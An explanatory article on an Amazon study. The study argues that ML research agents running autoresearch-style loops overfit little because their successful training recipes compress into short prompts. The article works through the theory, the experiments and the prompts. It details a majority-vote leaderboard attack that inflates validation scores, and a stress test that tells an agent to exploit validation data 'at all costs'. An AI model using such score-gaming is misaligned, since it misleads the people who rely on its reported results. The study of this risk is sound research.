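# Why machine learning research agents overfit so little: Amazon's compression explanation

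## The question, the Amazon study and the terms it uses

A machine learning research agent is a language model that runs experiments on other models. It edits a training script, runs it, reads the score and decides what to try next, and it may do this hundreds of times on the same data. Statisticians have long warned against this because a long enough search will find models that fit accidents of the data and do no better on anything else. This is called overfitting, and research agents seem to do it much less than the theory's worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) argues that this is because the recipes behind successful models are short enough to pass to another agent in a few dozen tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for memorized data.

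### Training, validation and holdout sets

A machine learning model is useful only if it does well on new examples. It could do well on the examples used to build it simply by storing the answers. A model that does well on those examples but badly on new ones has overfitted.

The standard protection against overfitting is to split the data. Developers fit models on the *training set* and score them repeatedly on the *validation set* while choosing among designs and settings. They use the *holdout set*, which many textbooks call the test set, only afterwards, to estimate the chosen model's true performance. *Datasets*, a lesson in Google's introductory machine learning course, teaches this three-way split and explains that validation and test sets "wear out" with repeated use.

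Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate spam filters, scores each on the same 1,000 messages and picks the one with the highest score. Even if every filter would sort 90% of all future mail correctly, their scores will differ, because some filters happen to suit those 1,000 messages better than others. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the winner will score about 92%, so the developer will expect 92% accuracy on future mail and get 90%. With 700 candidates, the winning score would be close to 93%, but the filter would be no better. Each score is a fair estimate on its own, but picking the largest one gives an estimate that is too high.

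The inflation can grow much faster when the developer learns from the scores. Suppose filters that treat the word "invoice" as suspicious scored slightly higher because those 1,000 messages happened to include an unusual number of fake invoices. The developer builds the next 20 filters around that rule, finds another rule that helps by luck, and builds on that one too. Choosing the next experiment based on earlier scores on the same validation set is called *adaptive reuse*. A gain that comes from adaptive reuse and is absent on fresh data is called *adaptive overfitting*.

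*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) argues that held-out data stops being an independent check once someone changes a model because of its score on that data. The model then depends on the data, and the usual statistical guarantee no longer applies. Hardt's main example was the machine learning competition, in which teams submit model after model to a public leaderboard and may rise in the rankings without improving their models. As a remedy, Hardt described an algorithm through which the analyst queries the held-out data, and which answers so that no single data point has much influence. Aaron Roth, who wrote the Amazon paper with two co-authors, also co-wrote that research.

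Bertran and colleagues define overfitting as the difference between a model's true loss and its validation loss. The true loss is the average error over everything the source of the data could produce, and the validation loss is the average error on the validation set. Nobody can observe the true loss directly, so the experiments estimate it with the loss on a holdout set. Because the validation and holdout sets come from the same source, usually by a random split of one pool, the study concerns only statistical luck. A small gap between the losses on the two sets is no evidence of how well a model would handle a different kind of data, or of whether the benchmark measures anything useful.

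### The loop that a research agent runs

The best-known version of the loop is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. Karpathy (2026) describes it as a small code repository with three files that matter. One file prepares the data and contains the code that scores a model, which the agent must not change. The second is the training script, which holds the whole model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a human writes in plain English.

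In each cycle, the agent edits the training script to try an idea, such as a smaller batch of data per step or a different learning rate. The script trains a small language model for five minutes and then scores it on validation text. The score is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better. The agent keeps the edit if the new score beats the best so far, and otherwise restores the previous version. Karpathy expects this setup to run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

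VentureBeat reported that 126 experiments in one overnight run lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. A two-day run tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then tested these on a model with twice as many layers and wrote, in a post that Creators' AI reproduced, that all of them carried over. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This 11% speed-up made the project famous, and Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, took it as a glimpse of how AI laboratories will work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, count autoresearch as evidence that AI can optimize a defined metric, but think it is still unclear how far AI can carry out AI research as a whole.

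Most attempts in such a run fail. A user who described an overnight session for O'Reilly counted 40 experiments, of which the agent kept nine and discarded 28, while three crashed. The agent keeps any edit that lowers the score, however slightly, so a long run will probably keep some edits that lowered it only by chance.

VentureBeat reported that one GitHub user raised this worry with Karpathy, asking whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. Autoresearch is poorly suited to answering this because Karpathy designed it around a single metric, with no second score from a holdout set. The success on a deeper model is encouraging evidence that the changes help at another size, but it doesn't show how much of the original gain on the validation set was luck.

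According to Kahn, some critics thought the idea was old and compared it to AutoML, a family of programs that already search for good model designs by running many experiments. Those programs tend to choose their next trial by random variation or by rules borrowed from evolution. Karpathy replied that autoresearch is far more powerful because a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. That freedom could increase or reduce overfitting. Arbitrary code could in principle encode anything the agent has found out about the validation data, whereas a program that picks from a fixed set of options can produce only those options. But an agent that has learned a great deal about machine learning practice may favor sensible changes over ones that scored well by chance.

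Bertran and colleagues use nearly the same loop. Their agent's instructions are headed "autoresearch", though the paper does not cite Karpathy. They tell the agent to edit the training script, run it, log the result, keep or revert the change, and never stop early. The agent runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus, through the coding tool Claude Code. In ordinary runs, the agent's workspace contains no validation examples. The agent submits a model and receives only the feedback the researchers allow. No agent sees the holdout set, which the researchers' software uses for scoring after the run ends.

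### Why the small amount of overfitting is a puzzle

According to the textbook account, a research agent's validation scores should become less accurate as it runs more experiments. By the same reasoning, human researchers should have had this problem long before. In a later essay, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Hardt notes that statisticians advise locking test sets in a vault, while researchers put them on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and each may have involved many more evaluations than it reported. Yet when researchers built new test sets for old benchmarks, they found that most improvements carried over.

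Researchers have proposed several reasons, but these are hard to test on the research community because nobody can erase what a field has learned from a benchmark and run the decade again with less feedback. A fresh copy of an agent, however, remembers nothing of an earlier run except what the researchers put in its prompt. They can therefore limit the information that passes from the validation set to the final model, count it, and see whether performance suffers. This control is the main reason for studying agents here.

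### The two publications and what each one claims

Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu posted their paper on 9 June 2026. All three work at Amazon Responsible AI; Roth is also at the University of Pennsylvania and Wu at Carnegie Mellon University. On 10 September 2026, Amazon's research site published Roth's article for a wider audience, *Why don’t machine learning research agents overfit?* (Roth, 2026).

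The Amazon study tests an idea about the *strategy* behind a model, meaning its recipe: the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal weights), the schedule, the handling of the data, and the regularization (any measure that discourages overfitting). A researcher may look at thousands of scores and still end up with a strategy that may be a short list of familiar choices. A strategy's *description length* is the number of bits needed to pick it out from a list of possibilities. Picking one item out of 1,024, for instance, takes ten bits. The list must be fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. A theorem then limits how far validation performance can stray from true performance when the description is short.

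General knowledge does not add to the length of the message, which only has to include what is specific to the task. An expert needs only a few words to tell another expert how to build a model, because both know what an optimizer is and which settings are normal. In the Amazon Science post, Roth compares a language model to a listener who already knows the field and can fill in whatever the message leaves out.

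The study uses three agents to measure how short the message can be. The *explorer* searches for a good model with feedback from the validation set. The *compressor* reads the record of that search and writes the explorer's strategy as a prompt of limited length. The *reproducer* is a fresh agent that builds a model from only the short prompt and the training set.

They ran three experiments on eight datasets, which cover tables, images, text, image generation and the prediction of human preferences:

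- In *output compression*, only the short prompt passes from explorer to reproducer, and the authors compare the two agents' models.
- In *input compression*, the explorer no longer receives numerical scores. It learns only whether each model beat the best so far, which is one bit per model.
- In the stress test, the authors give the explorer the validation examples themselves and tell it to maximize the validation score at all costs. If their explanation is right, gains that come from exploiting those examples should disappear when a reproducer works from a short prompt.

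The conclusions drawn from these experiments are stronger in Roth's post than in the paper. Bertran and colleagues write that benchmark-driven research has produced "surprisingly little overfitting", and that their results "support a description-length explanation" for it. According to the post's one-line summary, the shortness of the agents' strategies "prevents memorization and explains why" benchmark-driven research still leads to real advances. The post's first key takeaway is blunter still: "ML models don't overfit benchmarks."

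"Prevents" is too strong, because the stress test makes sense only if agents are able to overfit, and nothing in an ordinary agent forces it to choose strategies with short descriptions. Agents usually arrive at such strategies anyway, which would explain why their scores can be trusted.

The post's subtitle also describes agents as learning "compressible models of data", which leaves unclear what is short. The recipe for training the network is short, but the network itself may contain many millions of weights, which the experiments do not compress into a prompt. The reproducer uses the recipe to train a new network on the full training set. A small prompt therefore limits how much the *validation* data can influence the new model, but it does not limit how much of the training data the network memorizes.

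The paper distinguishes what it proves from what it observes, noting that its formal statements "are narrower than the empirical story." In output compression, the guarantee covers the reproducer's model but not the explorer's. If the two models perform alike, that is good evidence that the explorer's strategy was compressible, but it gives no rigorous bound on the explorer's own model. Input compression does bound the explorer's model directly.

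The body of Roth's post is more careful than its summary. Roth concedes that a language model might have memorized validation data during its own training, which would let information bypass the bottleneck, and that the authors have not yet tried datasets collected after the model's training ended. On human research, where the puzzle began, Roth calls the picture only "strongly suggestive". The evidence can hardly support a stronger claim, since every subject in the experiments was a language model.

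## Why a short description limits overfitting

The warning against adaptive reuse of a validation set comes from a worst case in which an analyst can use a few hundred scores to build a model that appears to predict coin flips. The maximum false gain depends on how many bits of information about the validation set reach the final model, which can be few even after a long search.

### Predicting coin flips by majority vote

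Suppose the labels of 5,000 validation examples are coin flips. No model can then be right more than half the time on new examples, whatever its design. An analyst who sees nothing but scores can still reach a validation accuracy of about 60%:

1. Submit 500 random guessers. Each one assigns a random label to every possible example, and always gives the same answer for the same example.
2. If a guesser scores below 50%, reverse all its answers.
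3. Combine the 500 guessers into one model that gives the majority answer for each example.

A random guesser gets 2,500 of the 5,000 examples right on average, with a standard deviation of about 35. Its average distance from 2,500 is about 28 (for a bell curve, the standard deviation times √(2/π)). Reversing the guessers that score below 2,500 gives every guesser a score of at least 2,500, so after step 2 they average about 2,528 right, or 50.56%.

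That edge is tiny, but the vote combines 500 of them. On any one example, an average of 252.8 guessers will be right, with a standard deviation of about 11.2. The majority is wrong only when fewer than 250 are right, which is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. Using a normal distribution, the majority is right with probability 0.5996, which matches the 60% figure. On new examples, the reversals are unrelated to the labels, so the combined model is right half the time.

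For k guessers and n examples, the expected validation accuracy is Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When k is much smaller than n, this is close to ½ + √(k/n)/π, so quadrupling the number of guessers doubles the false gain. With 5,000 guessers, one for each example, validation accuracy reaches 79%.

An analyst who kept only the best of the 500 guessers would see a validation accuracy of about 52%, a false gain of two points. The final vote uses the validation feedback and raises the false gain to ten points. It is the only adaptive step, because the analyst could have written all 500 guessers before seeing any score.

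*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a slightly weaker version of this attack, in which the analyst discards the guessers that score badly instead of reversing them. That leaves about 250 votes and, with the sizes used here, gives a validation accuracy of 57%. Blum and Hardt proved that the gain still grows at least in proportion to √(k/n) if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n. They also simulated a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is much finer than the 0.016 at which rounding would start to interfere. The leaderboard score improved greatly, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

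Real benchmarks have received far more submissions than this attack needs. In *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, Arora (2021) estimated that 10 million to 100 million models had been tested on the held-out images of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The usual held-out set has 50,000 images. If researchers had used their scores as the attacker does, ImageNet results would long ago have stopped showing how well models classify new images.

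A guarantee that assumes nothing about the analyst's behavior has to allow for this attack, even though nobody suggests that research agents combine random guessers this way. Such a guarantee therefore cannot rest on the number of experiments alone. It is better to count how much information about the validation labels reaches the final model. In this attack, that is 500 bits, because the model depends on the labels only through 500 yes-or-no decisions, one for each guesser, about whether to reverse it.

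### From one model to a list of models

Theorem 1 in the paper by Bertran and colleagues uses a count of this kind to derive a limit on overfitting. The proof takes two standard steps.

Start with one model that somebody chose before looking at the validation set. Its loss on each example must lie between 0 and 1. In classification, for instance, a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. Write R for the true loss and R̂ for the average loss on n validation examples, drawn independently from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than some amount ε:

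Pr( |R̂ − R| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

With 5,000 examples, the chance of a gap above two percentage points is at most 3.7%, and the chance of a gap above five points is less than 3 in 100 billion. The next step relies on this steep drop.

Now take a whole list of models, M, with |M| entries, again written down before anyone looks at the validation set. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound, and it holds even when the models resemble one another. Adding up Hoeffding's inequality over the list gives:

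Pr( some model on the list has a gap above ε ) ≤ 2|M|·exp(−2nε²)

Let δ be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept, say 5%. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε takes two lines:

2nε² = ln(2|M|/δ)

ε = √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list has a validation loss within ε of its true loss. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 1.9 points for a single model, 3.3 points for a list of 1,024 and 4.2 points for a list of a million. It grows slowly because the formula uses only the logarithm of the list's length. Identifying one model on a list of 2ᵏ takes k bits, so ε grows roughly as √(k/n).

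The coin-flip attack tests how tight this limit is. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose which guessers to reverse, each giving one possible final model. With |M| = 2⁵⁰⁰, the formula gives a limit of 18.7 points, while the attack produces a false gain of ten points. Both numbers grow as √(k/n), so the attack stays within about a factor of two of the limit at other sizes. No proof could therefore lower the limit by more than about half without assuming something about how the analyst uses the bits.

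### Why adaptive choice does no harm

Theorem 1 covers adaptive searches even though, as Blum and Hardt point out, Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the validation data.

The limit holds even when the analyst uses validation scores to choose a model, because the list M contains every model the search could have produced. In the coin-flip example, the list must include all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible votes, since the scores determined which one became the last submission and a different validation set would have led to another. Counting only the 501 submissions actually made would give a limit of 3.1 points, well below the true gap of ten. The guarantee covers all entries at once, so except in 5% of cases, no entry has a gap above the limit, and even an analyst searching for the most misleading one cannot exceed it.

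Each entry on the list needs a rule that turns it into a model. Bertran and colleagues call this rule the decoder, and it too must not depend on the validation data. In output compression, the entries are all the short prompts the compressor could write, and the decoder is the reproducer together with the training set and any random numbers it uses. The proof treats all of these as fixed in advance. The decoder can be arbitrarily complicated. A language model's enormous number of weights adds nothing to the description length if the weights would have been the same for any other validation set.

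Without this condition, a short prompt would not limit overfitting. A decoder could store a copy of the validation answers and return them whenever the prompt is "go". The prompt would be one word long and validation accuracy would be perfect, but the model might predict new examples poorly. For the same reason, the argument would be undermined if the language model's training data included the validation answers. The token limit also has to be set in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results uses the validation data in a way the count leaves out.

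Bertran and colleagues make the strategy pass through a short prompt, so they can count only the possible prompts and ignore the long record of scores. Applying the theorem directly to everything the explorer saw would give a limit too large to be useful. A score on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, a little over 12 bits, so 500 scores amount to about 6,100 bits, and the limit would be 65 points. Most of that information probably never influences the final strategy.

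### What the theorem guarantees for a short prompt

If a prompt may contain at most B tokens from a vocabulary V, there are at most |V|^(B+1) possible prompts, including the shorter ones. Putting this number into Theorem 1 gives the paper's Corollary 2:

|R̂ − R| ≤ √( ((B + 1)·ln|V| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The table shows the resulting limits in percentage points, for an illustrative vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and δ = 0.05. The validation sets in the study's classification tasks range from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and its main experiments use prompts of 32 and 64 tokens.

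| Token limit | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 19.6 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| 64 | 27.4 | 13.7 | 8.7 |

These limits are too loose to certify ordinary gains. If a reproducer given a 32-token prompt builds a model that scores 94% on 5,000 images, the corollary guarantees a true accuracy of only about 74%. The corollary would still hold if a search that raised measured accuracy from 91% to 94% had not improved true accuracy at all. Even with 50,000 examples, the limit is 6.2 points, which is larger than many published improvements.

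The corollary also does not apply directly to three of the study's eight tasks: language modeling, image generation and predicting human preferences. Their losses can exceed 1, so one would first have to cap or rescale them.

Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The compressor writes in a compact machine learning shorthand, and nearly all strings of 32 tokens are gibberish that no compressor would write. They therefore use the number of tokens as a practical stand-in for description length. They can control this number exactly and vary it to see when performance breaks down.

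The looseness has a second cause that better accounting cannot remove. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits, so 32 tokens can carry 531, enough for the whole coin-flip attack. If the explorer and reproducer had agreed on the same 500 random guessers beforehand, a 32-token prompt could encode all the reversals, and the reproducer's model would score 60% on labels that nobody can predict. Roth and his co-authors suggest that a few dozen tokens are too few to carry memorized data, but this understates the tokens' capacity when the validation set has only 5,000 examples.

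The claim is much more plausible for prompts that experts would recognize as training recipes. A prompt that gives a learning rate and a type of network has little room to encode information about individual examples. But this is an observation about what agents write, and Corollary 2 does not use it.

### Giving likely messages a smaller penalty

One way to use that observation is to stop treating all messages alike. The union bound only requires that the separate chances of failure add up to at most δ. Nothing forces them to be equal. Suppose a probability distribution p over messages is available before anyone sees the validation data. Each message m can then receive a share δ·p(m) of the total. Setting Hoeffding's expression equal to this share gives every message its own limit:

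ε(m) = √( (ln(1/p(m)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The more likely a message was from the start, the tighter its limit, so gibberish gets a very loose one. The formula reduces to Theorem 1 if p is uniform over the list, and it is the simplest case of the PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of results in which a distribution chosen in advance, called the prior, determines how much each outcome loosens the limit.

A language model can serve as the prior because it assigns a probability to any string of tokens. Bertran and colleagues propose replacing the term (B + 1)·ln|V| with −ln p(m), where p comes from a suitable language model. As a hypothetical example, if such a model predicted the prompts well enough to encode each token in three bits instead of 16.6, a 32-token prompt would take 96 bits. The limit would then fall from 19.6 to 8.4 points for 5,000 examples, and from 6.2 to 2.7 points for 50,000.

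The proposal follows work by Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2024) on image classifiers that take their instructions as text. According to Bertran and colleagues, that work used a language model as the prior over possible prompts and obtained limits tight enough to be informative. Its setting was simpler because the prompt itself determined the classifier for a single task. In the new proposal, a prompt summarizes a long search, and another agent has to train a new model from it.

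According to the Amazon paper, how to build a good prior for agent-written prompts is still an open question. The compressor is instructed to be as terse as possible, so it leaves out the predictable words that a language model would have encoded in few bits. The remaining text is mostly numbers and abbreviations, which are harder to predict, so three bits per token could be optimistic. The prior must also be independent of the validation data, which raises the same concern about contamination as the decoder does.

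Even if the prior had predicted the prompt with certainty, the limit would still be 1.9 points for 5,000 examples and 0.6 points for 50,000, because a finite sample is noisy even for a single model chosen in advance. Confirming smaller gains requires a larger validation set or a sharper inequality. The study gets its tighter guarantees from the ladder mechanism, where it counts the explorer's one-bit feedback instead of prompts.

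### From Rissanen to Rip van Winkle

The idea that short descriptions protect against overfitting is much older than research agents. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the better of two models of the same data is the one that takes fewer bits in total to state the model and encode the data with its help. Extra parameters are worth including only if they save more bits in encoding the data than they add to the description of the model. Rissanen used description length to choose a model, whereas Theorem 1 uses it to limit how misleading a model's score can be, regardless of how the model was chosen.

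Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) brought description length to adaptive analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The statistician David Freedman had illustrated the danger of adaptive analysis in a 1983 simulation. He picked the variables that looked significant in a dataset, then ran a regression with them on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships where none existed.

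Their result on description length is more general than Theorem 1. Suppose an analyst looks at a dataset and writes down one of |Y| possible results, and a second procedure then uses both the result and the dataset. If the second procedure fails with probability at most β for each result fixed in advance, it fails with probability at most |Y|·β when the result is chosen using the data. The failure can be of any kind, including overfitting. Description lengths add up across steps, so if an analyst learns ten bits from one step and five from the next, the probability of a later failure rises by a factor of at most 2¹⁵.

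Dwork and colleagues concluded that short results limit overfitting in two ways. The traditional argument is that a short hypothesis is less likely to overfit. A short result also reveals less about the dataset, so the analyst's later analyses of that dataset are less likely to overfit.

The group's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), relied on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect an answer, usually by adding noise. A short description may still reveal a fact about one person, which differential privacy rules out, while a differentially private answer may be very long. For research agents, the description-length approach has the practical advantage of working without added noise in the scores.

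It was hard to find a short description of a neural network. The obvious description, a list of the network's weights, is long. In 2018, Arora and three colleagues compressed trained networks substantially, using the fact that random noise added to one layer tends to fade in later layers. But Arora judged the resulting guarantees too weak to explain why a network with 20 million parameters can learn from 50,000 examples. Computer code is no better as a description, because it relies on large software libraries, and programmers wrote parts of those libraries after the benchmark appeared, perhaps in response to results on it.

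*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) proposes measuring the length of the description that a scientific referee would need to reproduce the result. That length depends on what the referee already knows. The paper's referee is *informed*, meaning familiar with everything known when the benchmark's held-out data was created, and *unbiased*, meaning ignorant of everything discovered since. The name comes from the story of a man who sleeps for many years and wakes up knowing nothing of what he has missed.

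The description can say "Train with momentum 0.9" to a referee who fell asleep in 2012, when the ImageNet data in question appeared, because momentum was already a standard technique. But it has to define batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, from scratch, because researchers introduced it later. Batch normalization may have become popular precisely because it improved scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet, so a referee who already knew about it would have indirect information about the held-out images. Arora and Zhang defined it with a diagram of 12 elements, which took about 100 bits.

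They then wrote full descriptions of two well-known image classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. They counted the English parts both at one bit per character and at ten bits per word. The first figure is close to published estimates of how predictable written English is. The second assumes a vocabulary of 875 words, the size of the controlled English used in aircraft maintenance manuals. They also made the counts with and without the methods of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The referee might reasonably know those methods already, because AlexNet's designers developed it on an earlier version of the data.

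For ResNet-152 the counts ranged from 426 to 1,032 bits. The network's measured error on the 50,000 held-out images was 4.49%, and the theory guaranteed a true error of at most 7.4% with the shortest description and 9.5% with the longest. DenseNet-264 had a measured error of 5.29% and a guaranteed error between 8.1% and 10.4%. (These errors count an answer as wrong only if the correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses.)

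Theorem 1 would allow a gap of 5.5 points for a 426-bit description. Arora and Zhang got 2.9 points because their inequality uses the fact that error rates near zero fluctuate less than error rates near 50%. With so many submissions to the benchmark, the worst-case limit allowed no useful conclusion, so this was a large improvement. But the limits are still several times larger than the difference between the two networks, so they can't show that ResNet-152 is really better.

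The bit counts also depend heavily on how one measures them. In a talk on the day the paper appeared, Arora described ResNet-34 in 190 words and put the description at about 2,500 bits, more than twice the paper's highest count for the much deeper ResNet-152. The estimated overfitting was still below 7%, but a measure that varies this much is more useful for ruling out severe overfitting than for judging small gains.

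Nobody can test whether a given description would be enough for Rip van Winkle, because real referees know what has happened since 2012 and can only imagine not knowing it. The Amazon study replaces this imaginary referee with the reproducer, which researchers can run to count how often it succeeds. Like the referee, the reproducer trains a new network from its own random starting point. It is informed, and the prompt is its only source of information about the explorer's scores. Unlike the referee, however, it has information from after 2012, and the token count does not include what it learned about these benchmarks during its own training.

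## Passing an agent's strategy through a short prompt

In output compression, the reproducer worked from a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. At both lengths, it matched or beat the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, counting a score up to 5% worse as a match. That margin is wide enough that a reproducer with no description would probably also have passed on two of the eight datasets.

### From the explorer to the reproducer

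The explorer is given a description of the problem and some starter training code. Bertran and colleagues kept its instructions neutral for these runs: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." For each model it submits, the explorer receives one number, the model's score on the validation set. The Amazon Science post calls this "full access to a validation set", but the explorer cannot read the examples.

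The explorer must complete at least 15 rounds, and some searches ran to several hundred. After each round, it adds a line to a table of results and logs its reasoning. A model that sets a new best validation score marks an *improvement checkpoint*. Each dataset had only four to eight of these.

The compressor writes a separate prompt for every checkpoint. It reads the explorer's logs, the table of results, the best training script and the code that prepares the data. It is told to write in dense expert shorthand and to leave out model weights and large pieces of data. It is also told to put the most important details first, because the software cuts off anything beyond the token limit.

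Up to four rounds of checking follow. In each round, an auditor agent compares the prompt with the explorer's code and looks for missing or ambiguous details. Another agent writes code from the prompt alone, which shows where a reader might misunderstand it. These checks don't weaken the theoretical guarantee, because the compressor may use any information, including validation scores, as long as only the short prompt reaches the reproducer.

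The reproducer works in a separate workspace that contains the training set and code for loading it and saving a model. It has no access to the explorer's code or logs, the validation set or the scoring program. It must implement the strategy, check that the script runs, and stop. It may make three attempts but may not try different settings or random seeds to find the best. The researchers' software then scores the saved model on the validation and holdout sets.

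The paper is inconsistent about whether this workspace includes starter training code. In the main text, the reproducer modifies such code, but in an appendix its training script is initially blank. Starter code would not leak validation results, because the researchers wrote it before the search began, but less would need explaining in the prompt.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the reproducer because the explorer's model is the best of many. Its validation score probably includes some luck that a single new training run is unlikely to repeat, so it is reasonable to let the reproducer pass with a somewhat lower score.

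Every agent was an instance of Claude Opus, so the compressor can leave out any detail that another copy of the model would fill in the same way. This helps keep the prompts short. The experiments did not test whether a different company's model could follow them, and such a model might need more than 32 tokens.

### The eight tasks

In each task, the holdout set is the same size as the validation set. Lower scores are better for every measure except accuracy.

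| Dataset | Task | Measure | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict from US census survey answers whether a person earns over $50,000 | Accuracy | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Gene expression | Classify synthetic examples with 20,000 features each | Accuracy | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| SST-2 | Decide whether a text from a film review is positive or negative | Accuracy | 67,000 | 20,000 |
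| CIFAR-10 | Sort tiny pictures into ten classes | Accuracy | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet-1K | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | Accuracy | 1.28 million | 25,000 |
| CIFAR-100 diffusion | Remove noise from tiny pictures, as image generators do | Mean squared error | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred | Log-loss | 160,000 | 5,000 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict the next token in Wikipedia articles | Bits per byte | 100 million tokens | 5 million tokens |

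For most tasks, the researchers randomly split the standard evaluation data into a validation half and a holdout half. WikiText-103's standard evaluation sets have only about 250,000 tokens each, so the researchers took all three sets from its much larger training text.

The sizes given for SST-2 are hard to explain. The training, validation and holdout sets in the paper add up to 107,000 examples, but the version it cites as its source, from a public collection of language tests called GLUE, has only about 70,000. If some examples appear in more than one set, SST-2 is a poor test of overfitting.

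A program written for the study generates the synthetic gene-expression data and adds errors to 8% of the labels. Because the data were made for the study, Claude is unlikely to have seen them during training, which makes them useful.

Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs) were limited to five to ten minutes, which kept the models small. On ImageNet, the explorer had ten minutes on eight GPUs and reached only about 66% accuracy. It had to start from scratch because the authors banned downloaded networks that might have seen the validation images. A recipe that fits into one script and ten minutes of training is likely to be short whatever the agent discovers. Large models are often trained in several stages on different data, and the study gives no evidence that 32 tokens could describe such a project.

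### What the prompts contain

The SST-2 prompt printed in the paper is a plain-English instruction to fine-tune DistilBERT, a small language model that anyone can download, by training it further on the labeled reviews. It specifies the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight decay of 0.01 (a mild pull of all weights toward zero), batches of 32 examples and a cap on the size of the gradients. The other instructions are to train until time runs out, without a learning-rate schedule, and then save the model.

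The name "DistilBERT" gives the reproducer a network with tens of millions of weights, which add nothing to the description length if nobody used the validation set to produce them. The other settings are ones an experienced engineer would probably try first, so this prompt may contain very little that the explorer learned from its scores.

The WikiText-103 prompt, for a custom language model, has the same 64-token limit but is much harder to read. It begins "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn nobias". The paper gives no key to the abbreviations, but most of them match features of two public programs by Karpathy, autoresearch and nanochat, the second of which trains small chat models. The readings below therefore follow the conventions of that code.

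| Shorthand | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| 12L 768 | 12 layers, in which 768 numbers represent each token |
| 6h128 | Six attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens), with 128 numbers each |
| rope | Rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its vectors |
| rmsn, embnorm, qkn | Rescaling signals to a standard size, including just after the input and inside attention |
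| nobias | No added constants in the linear layers |
| Oinitout | Output weights within each layer start at zero |
| sqrelu ff4x | Feed-forward blocks, four times as wide as the main signal, that square positive values and turn negative ones into zero |
| sc15 | A smooth cap that keeps the model's output scores between −15 and 15 |
| altVEg | Gated value embeddings in every other layer |
| x0L.1 rL1 | Each layer receives the running signal with weight 1 and the original input with weight 0.1, at least at the start |
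| muon.1 wd.2to0 | The Muon optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, and weight decay falling from 0.2 to 0 |
| aw e1 u.008 b.8/.95 | The AdamW optimizer for the remaining weights, with learning rates of 1 for the input embeddings and 0.008 for the output layer, and averaging settings of 0.8 and 0.95 |
| wu5 cd60 | Raise the learning rate over the first 5% of training and lower it over the last 60% |

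The last entry is ambiguous because "wu5" could also mean five steps. The reproducer had to guess, but its model still matched the explorer's, so either it guessed correctly or the choice made little difference.

"altVEg" compresses the most into the fewest characters. Value embeddings give each input token an extra vector, which the network adds to the information that attention passes between tokens, as *modded nanogpt lambdas* (2025) explains. According to Wang (2026), Karpathy's code adds them in every other layer, through a gate that controls how much is added. Six characters are enough to convey this to a reader who knows that code, but anyone else would need a paragraph of explanation.

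The explorer may not have discovered the whole recipe, since parts of it appear in the same public code. *GPT Transformer Model*, a page of documentation for nanochat, lists rotary embeddings, squared activations, normalization inside attention and after the input, and linear layers without added constants. It also gives defaults of 12 layers, six heads and a width of 768. *gpt model* gives the mixing weights of 1 and 0.1, the zero starting weights and the cap of 15 as standard settings. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) describes autoresearch's split between Muon and AdamW, which the prompt also uses.

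The explorer therefore probably took much of the design from Claude's knowledge of such code, or from the starter script, and used validation scores mainly to decide what to keep and to set the numbers. This would strengthen the case for short descriptions, because a compressor could in principle write "nanochat" and a list of changes, and that list would contain most of what came from the validation set.

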